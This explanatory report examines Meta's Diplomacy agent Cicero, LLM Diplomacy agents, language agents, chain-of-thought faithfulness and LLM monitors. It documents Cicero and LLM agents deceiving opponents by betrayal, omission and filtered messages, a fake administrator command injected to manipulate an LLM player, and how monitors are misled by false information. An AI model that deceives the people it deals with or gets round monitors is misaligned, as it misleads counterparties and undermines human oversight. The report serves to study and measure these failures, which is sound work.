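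The new plan includes a partial remedy for faulty world models: a monitor would compare observations with the model's predictions while the system runs and alert people to any mismatch, much as Soteria stops when a tool's result contradicts its contract. This works well for errors that become visible before they do damage. In the robot's case, a broken plate would be the first sign that the description of `drop` is wrong, and it would come early enough to save the vase.

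## A planner that speaks through a language model: the Diplomacy agent Cicero

A planner for an agent that negotiates has to predict what people will do, as well as the kind of outcome a household robot's planner predicts, such as what happens to plates and vases. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, is a well-documented example. Diplomacy players often lie, so the game is a hard test of whether a planner can keep a language model honest.

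### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The board has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins outright. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Then all players submit their orders at the same time, one for each army or fleet.

A unit can move, stay where it is or support another unit, including another player's. If two units with equal support try to enter the same region, usually neither gets in, so players rarely make progress without help. They bargain for help in the conversations, but no agreement is binding. A player who promised to support an attack can order something else, and the attacker finds out only when everyone's orders are revealed.

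### How Cicero plays a turn

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero's planner and language model work together. Cicero starts each turn by predicting what every player will do. It uses an imitation model, trained on human games from the website webDiplomacy, to estimate how likely each set of orders is, given the board and Cicero's conversations.

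Without the planner, this model is easy to fool. In one position it gave a probability of about 94% to England shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave Belgium a probability of 85%. In human games such a message usually follows a real agreement, and the model had learned the association without learning what causes what. According to the paper's supplement, planning eliminates this weakness because the planner also evaluates whether a move would be good for the player making it.

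The planner does this with an algorithm called piKL, which assumes that each player $i$ wants a high score but also tends to play as people do. For every player, piKL applies the exponential rule for restraining a search, with the imitation model's probabilities $\tau_i$ as the reference distribution. The scores come from a value function, a neural network that takes the board as input but not the messages. Meta trained this network largely by having the program play against itself.

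France's best orders depend on England's, and England's on France's, so piKL works in rounds. In round $t$ it calculates $Q_i^{t-1}(a)$, the expected score of each action $a$ against the other players' average policies so far, meaning the probabilities of their actions. It then sets

$$\pi_i^{\Delta t}(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q_i^{t-1}(a)/\lambda}$$

and averages the result with the earlier rounds. The averages converge on an equilibrium, where no player could get a better balance of high score and human-like play by changing policy alone. Because conversations are private, Cicero runs 256 rounds separately with each opponent, and considers up to 35 actions per player.

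The value of $\lambda$ strongly affects how often the planner predicts betrayal. Suppose the imitation model gives England an 80% chance of keeping an agreement, and breaking it would raise England's expected score by 0.05, on a scale where a perfect game scores 1 and the average player gets 0.14. With the other players' policies held fixed, the predicted chance that England breaks the agreement is 23% for $\lambda = 0.3$, 57% for $\lambda = 0.03$, and practically 100% for $\lambda = 0.003$. A planner that used only the smallest value would predict that nearly everyone will betray it for a small gain, and would miss most chances to cooperate. Cicero therefore bases its predictions on a mixture of six values, from 0.001 to 0.3 before adjustments for the position, to cover both opponents who mostly do what they said and those who take whatever they can get.

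For its own action, Cicero uses a single small value, $\lambda = 3 \times 10^{-3}$, and picks

$$a_i^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; \big[\, u_i(a, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a) \,\big]$$

where $u_i(a, \pi_{-i})$ is the action's expected score against the other players' predicted policies $\pi_{-i}$. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted the conversations to shape Cicero's expectations of others more strongly than its own choice, so that it could depart from the usual human move when that move was poor. The departure can be cheap. An action that people would choose a hundred times less often loses only $0.003 \times \log 100 = 0.014$ in this comparison, or 1.4 percentage points of expected score.

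Even an agent trained to stay close to human play can find strategies that people avoid. Meta's Diplodocus, which plays a version of Diplomacy without messages, also uses human-regularised planning. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly as a naval power in the early game. Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy player and one of Cicero's developers, still does not use the full opening because it commits Germany heavily to one alliance.

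### From plan to message

Once the planner has chosen an action, it passes the dialogue model an "intent", which consists of the action Cicero currently plans to play and an action for the player it is writing to. For the recipient, the planner picks the action that would help Cicero most from those the recipient is reasonably likely to take. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the dialogue model might ask for that support.

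The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To teach it to follow intents, Bakhtin and colleagues had to label almost 13 million human messages with the actions they implied. They trained a separate model to infer the orders from the conversation rather than use the orders that players submitted later, since some players had lied and others had changed their plans. Before training this model, they removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, based on how likely someone was to complain of a lie on the following turn.

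Several filters then check each candidate message. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense. Another filter uses a model that predicts actions from dialogue, and rejects a message if it makes Cicero's planned action noticeably less likely under that model. A value filter, described below, looks for messages that would harm Cicero's position. The planner recomputes the intents whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. When time runs out, Cicero plays its latest intended action.

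To test the intents, two expert players on the team rated unfiltered messages for 126 game situations without knowing which version of the model had written each one.

| Version of the dialogue model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

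Adding intents to a model that already saw the board reduced the share of messages that conflicted with the plan from about 17% to 7%. This is good evidence that a planner can control what a language model talks about. But the ratings compare each message with the plan at one moment, so they do not measure whether Cicero later did what it said it would.

Meta entered Cicero in 40 league games in 2022, and the human players did not know they were playing against a program. Each turn allowed five minutes of negotiation. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

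The intents may have contributed little to these scores. In simulated games against six agents that only imitated people, Cicero averaged 32.0%, and a version without intents or filters averaged 35.5%. The number of messages mattered most against these opponents. They had learned that friendly players write a lot, so an agent could make them friendlier by writing more. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore distrust such simulations as a test of dialogue. The result also shows another way to exploit an agent that has learned only to imitate.

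### How a sincere promise gets broken

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Their main method was to base every message on the action Cicero planned to play. They chose not to let the planner search for whatever message would benefit Cicero most, true or false. However, an agent that talks about its real plans may reveal an attack to its target.

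The method ensures that Cicero's promises are sincere when it sends them, but doesn't require Cicero to keep them. Suppose Cicero plays France and tells England that it will keep its fleet out of the English Channel. At that point, staying out has an expected score of 0.200 and entering has 0.190, so the message matches the plan. Germany then proposes a joint attack on England. The planner runs again, and the expected score for entering the Channel rises to 0.215.

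The promise affects Cicero's choice through the imitation model, which has read it. Say the model thinks that a person who had made this promise would stay out with 90% probability and enter with 5%. The two actions then compare as follows:

$$\text{stay out: } 0.200 + 0.003 \log 0.90 = 0.1997$$

$$\text{enter: } 0.215 + 0.003 \log 0.05 = 0.2060$$

Cicero enters the Channel. With these probabilities, the penalty for breaking the promise is $0.003 \times \log 18$, or about 0.009, so any gain of more than 0.9 percentage points outweighs it. The supplement gives a similar description of the term's effect, which is that Cicero prefers to be consistent with its dialogue when several actions have similar values.

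A human player would also consider that England will remember this next year. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how dialogue affects relationships over a whole game. The objective omits something that people value, and the planner sacrifices it when doing so improves the objective enough.

Nothing in the design requires Cicero to tell England about the new plan either. A separate model, with some added rules, decides when to write and to whom, and it does not receive the intents as input. If Cicero does write to England again, the value filter may keep the attack out of the message. For each of eight candidate messages, the filter predicts how the recipient would react and estimates the expected score of Cicero's planned action. If the candidates differ enough, which happens about 15% of the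 time, the filter discards the three with the lowest values. A message that hints at the attack would lead England to defend the Channel, so it would score badly. A pleasant message about Russia would pass, so England could misjudge the situation even if every sentence it receives is true.

Bakhtin and colleagues defend this discretion with the example of rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should announce that they are about to play rock. That defence is fair in a game, but in an agent that negotiates for a business, the same filter would systematically hold back the facts the other side most needs.

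Even the match between message and current plan was looser than the basic design implies, for three reasons:

- The filter for contradictions caught only 65% of the mismatches in a test that contained 20 of them, and it rejected 24% of the other messages too.
- In the fast league games, a separate machine handled the conversation with each player and did not stop for messages from anyone else. A message to England could therefore be slightly out of date about what Germany had just offered.
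- The planner set the intents for the current turn only. For later turns, the actions came from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year reflected what a person might plan to do, with no decision by the planner behind it.

### The transcripts and the "changed its mind" defence

Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the records of Cicero's games and disputed the claim that it was honest. They found cases of deception that the original paper had not reported, and they gave three main examples.

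In one game Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany that Germany would move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea if anyone invaded. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. The last example was unrelated to strategy on the board. When a player asked Cicero where it had been after its computers failed for ten minutes, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

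Mike Lewis, a member of Meta's Cicero team, had already said publicly that Cicero's messages match its current plans and that it never intentionally backstabs, but that it sometimes changes its mind. This explanation fits the second example well, since the design allows Cicero to make an agreement and then change its plan when it gets a better offer. Park and colleagues argue that it cannot explain the first example, because Cicero had already planned the betrayal with Germany when it reassured England.

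The order of the messages makes an innocent change of mind implausible, but it does not show what the planner was doing. Cicero's plan could have switched to helping England and back again within minutes. The message to England could also have contradicted the plan without the filter catching it. Or the problem may have been that Cicero promised help only *if* someone invaded, because an intent is a list of planned orders and cannot express a condition. Only a record of the intents behind each message could help us tell these explanations apart.

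None of them would have helped England. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, and they deliberately leave out whether the system has beliefs or intentions of its own. They also distinguish between making a commitment honestly and keeping it. Meta's design addresses whether Cicero makes commitments honestly but gives very little weight to whether it keeps them, so "it changed its mind" describes the fault accurately but doesn't excuse it.

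The girlfriend message has a different cause. A planner can keep a language model consistent only about what its plan represents, and Cicero's intents contain only game actions, so the planner had no control over what the model said about anything else. Bakhtin and colleagues knew that the model invented details about personal life, and they blocked about a hundred words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", to reduce this.

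### Counting broken commitments

Selected transcripts show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The people knew they would face a computer. Cicero won 20 games.

A program translated each message into a formal description of the moves it mentioned. When a player committed to a move and then ordered something else, the program flagged the message as a broken commitment.

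| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| Humans to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Humans to humans | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Cicero broke its commitments to people half as often per message as people broke theirs to each other. This only weakly supports the word "largely" in Meta's claim. About half of the messages the detector flagged were false alarms (precision 0.51), and it missed more than a quarter of the broken commitments (recall 0.71). Both figures come from a sample of about 4,800 messages that contained only 28 actual broken commitments.

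The detector also checks only specific moves and looks back only one message. It cannot recognise a false offer of alliance, which Wongkamjan and colleagues say is a common way for people to lie, so the human rate is probably too low. But the detector would also miss some of Cicero's worst behaviour, such as a betrayal prepared over a long conversation.

The comparison also depends on whether flagged messages are counted as a share of all messages or per player. Cicero sent about twice as many messages per game as a human player did, and each copy of Cicero averaged 1.3 flagged messages per game, nearly the same as the 1.4 for each person. Someone who deals with the agent for a whole game may care more about the number per game than about the rate per message.

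People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people, so they did not experience Cicero as more honest. Their suspicions are poor evidence of actual lying, however, because they correctly identified only five lies among the messages between humans. People also sent Cicero 273 deliberate lies, compared with 45 to each other.

The study also suggests that Cicero wins mainly because it moves its armies better. This weakens a more hopeful reading of the league result, that an honest negotiator beat dishonest ones by negotiating well. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Against humans, 10.9% of Cicero's attempts at persuasion succeeded, compared with 21.1% of people's attempts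 to persuade each other. An agent that is stronger than its opponents on the board has less need to deceive them, so Cicero's rate of broken promises might rise against better players.

### Language models playing alone

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that lets any language model play the full game without special training. The software describes the board in text and lists every legal move. The model negotiates and chooses its own orders, so the agent is a language model alone.

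To test their reliability, four models each played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages and sorted them by type. Another judged from the next set of orders whether France had kept them. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2.

| Model | Promises of defence broken | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
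|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand the strategic drawbacks of promises and break the ones that would restrict them most, but incompetence could produce much the same pattern. A player can often keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas keeping a promise of support requires an order that names the right unit and destination. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and between 6% and 14% of the models' orders in the main benchmark were invalid, so some of the apparent betrayals were probably failed attempts to help.

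The gap between Cicero's 0.76% and the 35% to 51% doesn't measure the planner's effect on honesty, because the two studies calculated their rates differently. Wongkamjan and colleagues divided by all messages, including greetings and questions, while Duffy and colleagues divided by promises. If a player sends 100 messages, makes five promises and breaks two, its rate is 2% by the first method and 40% by the second.

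The opponents and the judges also differed. Cicero played against experienced people and copies of itself, while the language models in the main benchmark played against six copies of a small model, Devstral Small. A parser that recognises specific moves judged Cicero, while GPT-4o judged the language models by broader criteria. In a check on 50 messages, three GPT-4o judges with different settings agreed 84% of the time, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance ($\kappa = 0.5$). Since all three judges were the same model, the check measures how consistent GPT-4o's judgments are, not whether they are correct.

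A fair test would have Cicero and a language model play the same seat against the same opponents, with one judge counting promises for both. The language model should be recent and told to keep its promises, because Duffy and colleagues used only simple prompts in their main benchmark, and the four models they tracked are now well behind the best.

Newer results do not provide a rate of broken promises for pure LLM agents to compare with Cicero's. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model as a judge to compare the tactics of people and LLMs and relate them to success in the game, but it does not measure whether players keep promises. *Age of LLM* (2026) tests more recent models in a two-player war game and matches their messages to what they did in the same half-turn. Models that were building a missile silo mentioned it much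 less often than other routine actions and covered it with small talk about the economy, though nobody had told them to hide anything. Pure LLM agents can therefore also mislead by omission, even without a value filter. Roughly 28% of the final messages from losing models contained threats or boasts, and near 50% of those from DeepSeek V4 Pro did. But with only two players, the game has no allies to betray, so it cannot provide a comparable rate of broken promises.

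The evidence on resisting deception favours the planner somewhat more. Duffy and colleagues set up a position where every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Inserting a fake command from an administrator into its messages improved another power's attitude in 31% of attempts, and lying did so in 11%. The target was always Mistral Small, so stronger models may resist better. A command in a message cannot directly set the orders of an agent like Cicero. A message can change its predictions, but the planner still compares possible actions by their expected scores. When people tried to persuade Cicero in the 2024 games, they succeeded 8.6% of the time, well below their success rate with each other.

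### Using Cicero's value function to detect deception

The value function that can lead Cicero to break a promise can also estimate how much another player would gain from a betrayal. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to warn people about offers that are too good to be true.

Suppose player $j$ asks player $i$ to take action $\hat a_i$ and promises to take $\hat a_j$ in return. Let $a_i$ be what $i$ would otherwise have done, and $a_j$ what $j$ might do instead of keeping the promise. The value function $u$ gives three quantities:

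$$\text{bait} = u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(a_i, \hat a_j)$$

$$\text{switch} = u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(\hat a_i, a_j)$$

$$\text{edge} = u_j(\hat a_i, a_j) - u_j(a_i, a_j)$$

The bait is what the victim expects to gain by accepting the offer. The switch is what the victim loses if the other player cheats, and the edge is what the cheating player gains from the victim's cooperation. In one example, Austria begs its ally Italy to support its army in Serbia against Turkey, but Austria could use the chance to take Trieste from Italy. The bait for Italy is 0.054, the switch is 0.102 and the edge for Austria is 0.011. All three are positive, so the offer is worth examining more closely.

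A small neural network combines these numbers with a numerical summary of the message's text and estimates the probability that the message is deceptive. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages from games between people. The senders had marked 80 of these messages as lies when they sent them.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Value function and text | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
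| The human recipients | 0.252 | 0.203 |

The detector caught 19 of the 80 lies and raised one false alarm. Llama flagged nearly half of all messages, which would make its warnings useless during a game. It is a small and rather old model, so the comparison is little evidence of what a current one could do. It is also unclear how much the value function contributed, because the main comparison doesn't include a text-only version of the classifier.

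In a larger collection of games that included Cicero, the method flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers agreed with 72.7% of the warnings. The 72.7% figure is probably a better guide than the 95% figure to how the detector would perform in use.

Most of the lies it missed in the first test never reached the value function in a usable form. Of these 61 lies, 41 contained no explicit moves for the program to extract. Bait, switch and edge can't be calculated for a lie about friendship, because it contains no orders. The program extracted the moves wrongly from the other 20, and correcting those errors by hand raised recall only to 0.300.

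A designer could also have Cicero apply the calculation to its own promises. Before offering to stay out of the Channel, Cicero could calculate how much it would gain by breaking that promise, and not make it if the gain was large. The designer could also add a penalty for broken promises to the rule that chooses Cicero's action, whereas a pure LLM agent has no such number to adjust. In the example above, a penalty of 0.01 would be enough to keep the fleet out of the Channel.

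Both changes would need a program that recognises promises in ordinary language, and the parser from the 2024 study was right about only half of the broken promises it reported. They would also need a trustworthy estimate of what each side stands to gain. Diplomacy allows for one because its rules are fixed and a program can play against itself as often as necessary, but nobody has a comparable estimate for a salary negotiation or a divorce.

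## What an outsider can learn from goals, plans and written reasoning

Auditability is how well an outsider can tell from an agent's records what the agent is pursuing and why it acted. For example, a log of Cicero's intents would have let outsiders check whether its promise to England matched its plan. A hybrid agent can keep a formal goal and a plan that it must carry out. A pure LLM agent can keep its goal as a sentence in a file, which the language model rereads as it works, and it usually also writes a chain of thought. An auditor needs to know whether each of these records causes the action, whether it leaves out anything that influenced the decision, and whether a person could realistically check it.

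### A formal goal and plan

The household robot's software carries out only the steps in the planner's output, so the plan causes the robot's actions. An auditor can test how the goal affects the plan by deleting one of the goal's clauses and rerunning the planner. A classical planner's only inputs are the domain file and the problem file, so those two files and the planner's code contain everything that determined the plan.

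The goal and plan don't contain the reasons for the goal. If the robot moves a vase of flowers that the owner wanted left alone, the problem file shows that the goal included `(not (on vase table))`, but not why the language model took "clear the table" to include the flowers.

The goal for clearing the table has three clauses and the plan has four steps, so the owner can read both in under a minute. The owner can also find out why the plan drops the vase on the floor instead of putting it on the shelf. Adding `(on vase shelf)` to the goal produces a five-step plan, so the planner chose the floor to save one step.

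Larger specifications take longer to check. Soteria's rules for airline bookings, shop orders and files needed a few hours of human work per benchmark, which is still feasible for a company.

### Explaining a plan to someone who pictures the task differently

People can find a correct plan puzzling if their idea of the task differs from the planner's model of it. Suppose the owner has forbidden the robot to leave anything on the floor, and the robot clears the table in two trips and seven steps. An owner who thinks the robot can carry two things at once expects five steps: pick up the plate, pick up the vase, go to the shelf, and put each one down. A proof that the seven steps reach the goal would not explain why the robot goes back to the table.

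Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, called explanations given purely in the planner's own terms a "soliloquy". They proposed that the planner should instead correct the person's picture of the task. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines this formally. Let $M^R$ be the robot's model of the task and $M^R_h$ the model that the person thinks the robot has. Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ under model $M$, and $C^*_M$ the lowest cost of any plan under that model. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ is the cheapest under $M^R$. An explanation is a set of changes $\mathcal{E}$ to the person's model that makes the same plan the cheapest there too:

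$$C(\pi^*, M^R_h + \mathcal{E}) = C^*_{M^R_h + \mathcal{E}}$$

The owner who expected five steps needs only one change, which is that the robot can hold only one thing at a time. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes the original method, which searches the differences between the two models for the fewest changes that are enough.

These explanations could also help people find errors in the planner's world model. Suppose the owner forbids breakages, but the robot still plans to drop the vase because its description of `drop` does not mention breaking. To justify this plan, the explanation has to include the claim that dropping a vase does not break it. The owner knows this is false and can correct the description. But a minimal explanation leaves out every difference that does not affect the current plan, so other errors can stay hidden until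 a later task.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that participants in user studies understood explanations of this kind and thought them necessary. It notes that an established version of the method assumes the program has the user's model, whereas a household robot would have to estimate what its owner believes. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) argues that people cannot understand such explanations well when the models are very complex.

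The robot can also accept a less efficient plan that is closer to what the person expects. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical study, describes this "explicable" planning as a way to avoid the need for explanations. But the robot still has to know what the person expects.

### Goals written in plain language

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue for agents that store their goals as ordinary sentences. Their "language agent" consists of a language model and files of sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. A program repeatedly gives the relevant sentences to the model, which writes a plan and revises it as things happen. In Smallville, a simulated town of such agents, an agent called Sam Moore had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day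 persuading the others to vote for him. A language agent is a pure LLM agent because the language model makes the plans, even though the goals are written down.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that the design eases three problems with agents trained by reinforcement learning. One is reward misspecification, a mismatch between the score used in training and what the designers want. Researchers once tried to teach an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, but it learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent can receive the instruction in English, and its language model already has enough common sense to distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

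Another problem, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even with a correct score. The system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. For example, an agent learned to open chests in places with many chests and few keys. In places with many keys and few chests, it then treated collecting keys as a goal in itself. A language agent that knows what keys are for should take only as many as it needs.

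The third problem is that nobody can read a neural network's reasons from its weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that this remains true of the language model inside a language agent. But they point out that human neurons are also hard to interpret, yet we still explain what people do by their beliefs and desires. A language agent's stored sentences allow the same kind of explanation.

To illustrate the possible benefit, they start with an estimated risk of about 10% that humans lose control of a very capable AI and suffer an existential catastrophe, then lower it to either 0.05% or 1.9%. The result depends on what number they assign to phrases such as "very substantially", so these figures express their confidence and are not measurements.

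In a related argument, Herd expected developers to give language models memory, tools and routines for checking their own work, because these additions make the models more useful. The program around the model could then repeat the natural-language rules that Herd favours, including one to accept correction, as often as necessary. Herd thought this would take little extra effort, because developers need much of the same machinery to keep an agent working on any goal. But Herd did not consider it a complete solution, because the agent's interpretation of its goals could drift as it learns, and its transcripts would soon become too long for people to read.

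Both arguments mainly compare language agents with older designs that have no readable goal. The comparison with a hybrid agent is less one-sided. "Clear the table without breaking anything" covers the vase, the plate and objects that nobody thought to list. A PDDL goal would cover them all only if the planner had the right symbols and action descriptions. However, the language model can give the sentence too little weight when it chooses an action, whereas a sound planner cannot return a plan that fails its formal goal.

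### Objections to relying on stored text

Stored text may not have its usual meaning for the system that uses it. One reader imagined an agent whose program stores the opposite of every task and reverses it before acting. The file would contain "Do not write a poem" while the agent wrote one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that outsiders can still interpret the file if they can use the agent's architecture to work out how to translate it.

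The reply works for that example because the reversal happens in ordinary code that people can read. It does not help with the language model, since nobody can work out from billions of weights how it will interpret "tidy" in an unfamiliar room. A planner's code determines how it treats every clause, but a symbol like `broken` gets its meaning only from the action descriptions that use it.

Other readers asked what happens when the world changes and the language model lacks the concepts it needs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that new concepts appear slowly enough for developers to update the model, though keeping up with new facts may be harder. In the paper they imagine a mining submarine, out of contact with people, that discovers intelligent life harmed by the mining. The agent has no name for the creatures but can still reason about a "new lifeform". It might wrongly continue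 mining, as a human crew might, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect it to write down reasons that people can understand. A classical planner would do worse, because its model would have no symbol for the creatures and so its plan would not mention them.

The language model may also be vulnerable to attack or have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the model would struggle to pursue a secret plan. They argued that nobody tells the model its answers control an agent, and that its weights do not change while the agent runs, so it would have to store the plan in memory that people can read. A critic replied that a capable model could recognise its situation from the prompt, which might list earlier attempts and explain why they failed. The model could then work out the same plan again at every step without storing it.

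Newer models support the critic's first point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released in September of that year, includes examples of the model reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. Developers can no longer assume that a model has no information about how people are using it, although these examples are not evidence of a secret plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied to concerns about outside attacks that security matters just as much for other kinds of agent. But a goal stored as a sentence is less protected than a planner's goal file, because the model reads it together with web pages and messages that may contain an attacker's instructions. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%, so about two in a thousand still succeeded.

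### What the chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought gives an auditor more detail than a stored goal, but it does not always influence the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it has to when a task requires a long series of dependent steps. Nearly all leading language models pass information through a fixed number of layers for each word fragment, and a result from a late layer can return to an earlier one only through the text the model writes. The model therefore has to use that text as working memory. On easier tasks, it may write out its reasoning without needing to.

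*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested how much a model's written reasoning influences its answer by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for the answer. If the model gives the same answer after the first few sentences as it does after all of them, the rest probably had little effect. The effect varied considerably between tasks.

Most later experiments tested whether the chain of thought is complete. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and a complete chain of thought would mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

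Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. Among answers that the hints had influenced, the share that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These rates are uncertain, because different ways of classifying the same answers produced results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an auditor who sees only the final answers would miss most of them.

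Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had dismissed early results of this kind because a language agent's prompts would not contain biased hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found misleading reasoning without any hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, and collected ten answers to each question from every model. They counted a pair as unfaithful if three conditions held:

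- The model was correct at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- Its errors in the pair went in the same direction as that general leaning.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, correctly denied that a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered "no" again, arguing that places on different continents cannot meaningfully be south of each other. Someone who read only one of these arguments might find it acceptable.

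GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had 0.04%, or two pairs. These last two models look far better here than in the hint test partly because Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all pairs, while the hint test counts only answers that a hint had already influenced. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that different wording may have led the models to recall different facts rather than to invent a justification afterwards.

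An incomplete chain of thought can still describe real reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model may use a hint every time but mention it only sometimes. Sampling more answers to the same question sharply raised the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's hint, but hardly changed it for some other hints. This result is only suggestive because the automatic judge was poor at recognising mentions, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%.

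For safety, the most important cases are those where a model must reason in writing to do something harmful. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied clues that a model could not use without a chain of thought. According to METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025), the chain of thought in these cases almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to detect that the model had used the clue. This fits the explanation that Korbak and colleagues give, though they caution that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and that a model could write harmless reasoning while leaving out the part that matters.

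### Whether a monitor can use the reasoning

Even a complete chain of thought is useful only if the reader can understand it and notice what is wrong. Agents write far more than people can read, so developers increasingly use other language models as monitors. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had suggested a similar approach, in which an older model rates how dangerous a newer model's plans are.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such monitors find mistakes. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps. Physicists and AI models independently looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, then acted as monitors.

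The monitors' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions caught and the share of sound solutions passed, was 0.637. Random guessing would score 0.5. When the monitors also received the correct final answer, the score rose to 0.796, mostly because they could now compare answers. The share of wrong-answer solutions they caught rose by about 30 percentage points. There was no evidence that they got better at catching the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a false step.

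Yeadon and colleagues then gave the monitors false information. When they presented a faulty solution's own wrong answer as the certified correct one, the share of faulty solutions that monitors flagged fell by 66 percentage points, to 39 points below the share flagged when monitors had no answer. When the certified answer contradicted a sound solution, the share of sound solutions that monitors flagged rose by 58 points, and most of the new flags were on a step in the middle.

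This weakness matters for agents because a harmful shortcut can produce a good result. A monitor may accept bad reasoning about how to clear a table because the table ends up clear. People also find it hard to locate errors in reasoning. In a pilot for the same study, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on which step contained it. With a PDDL plan, a verifier can identify the exact step that fails.

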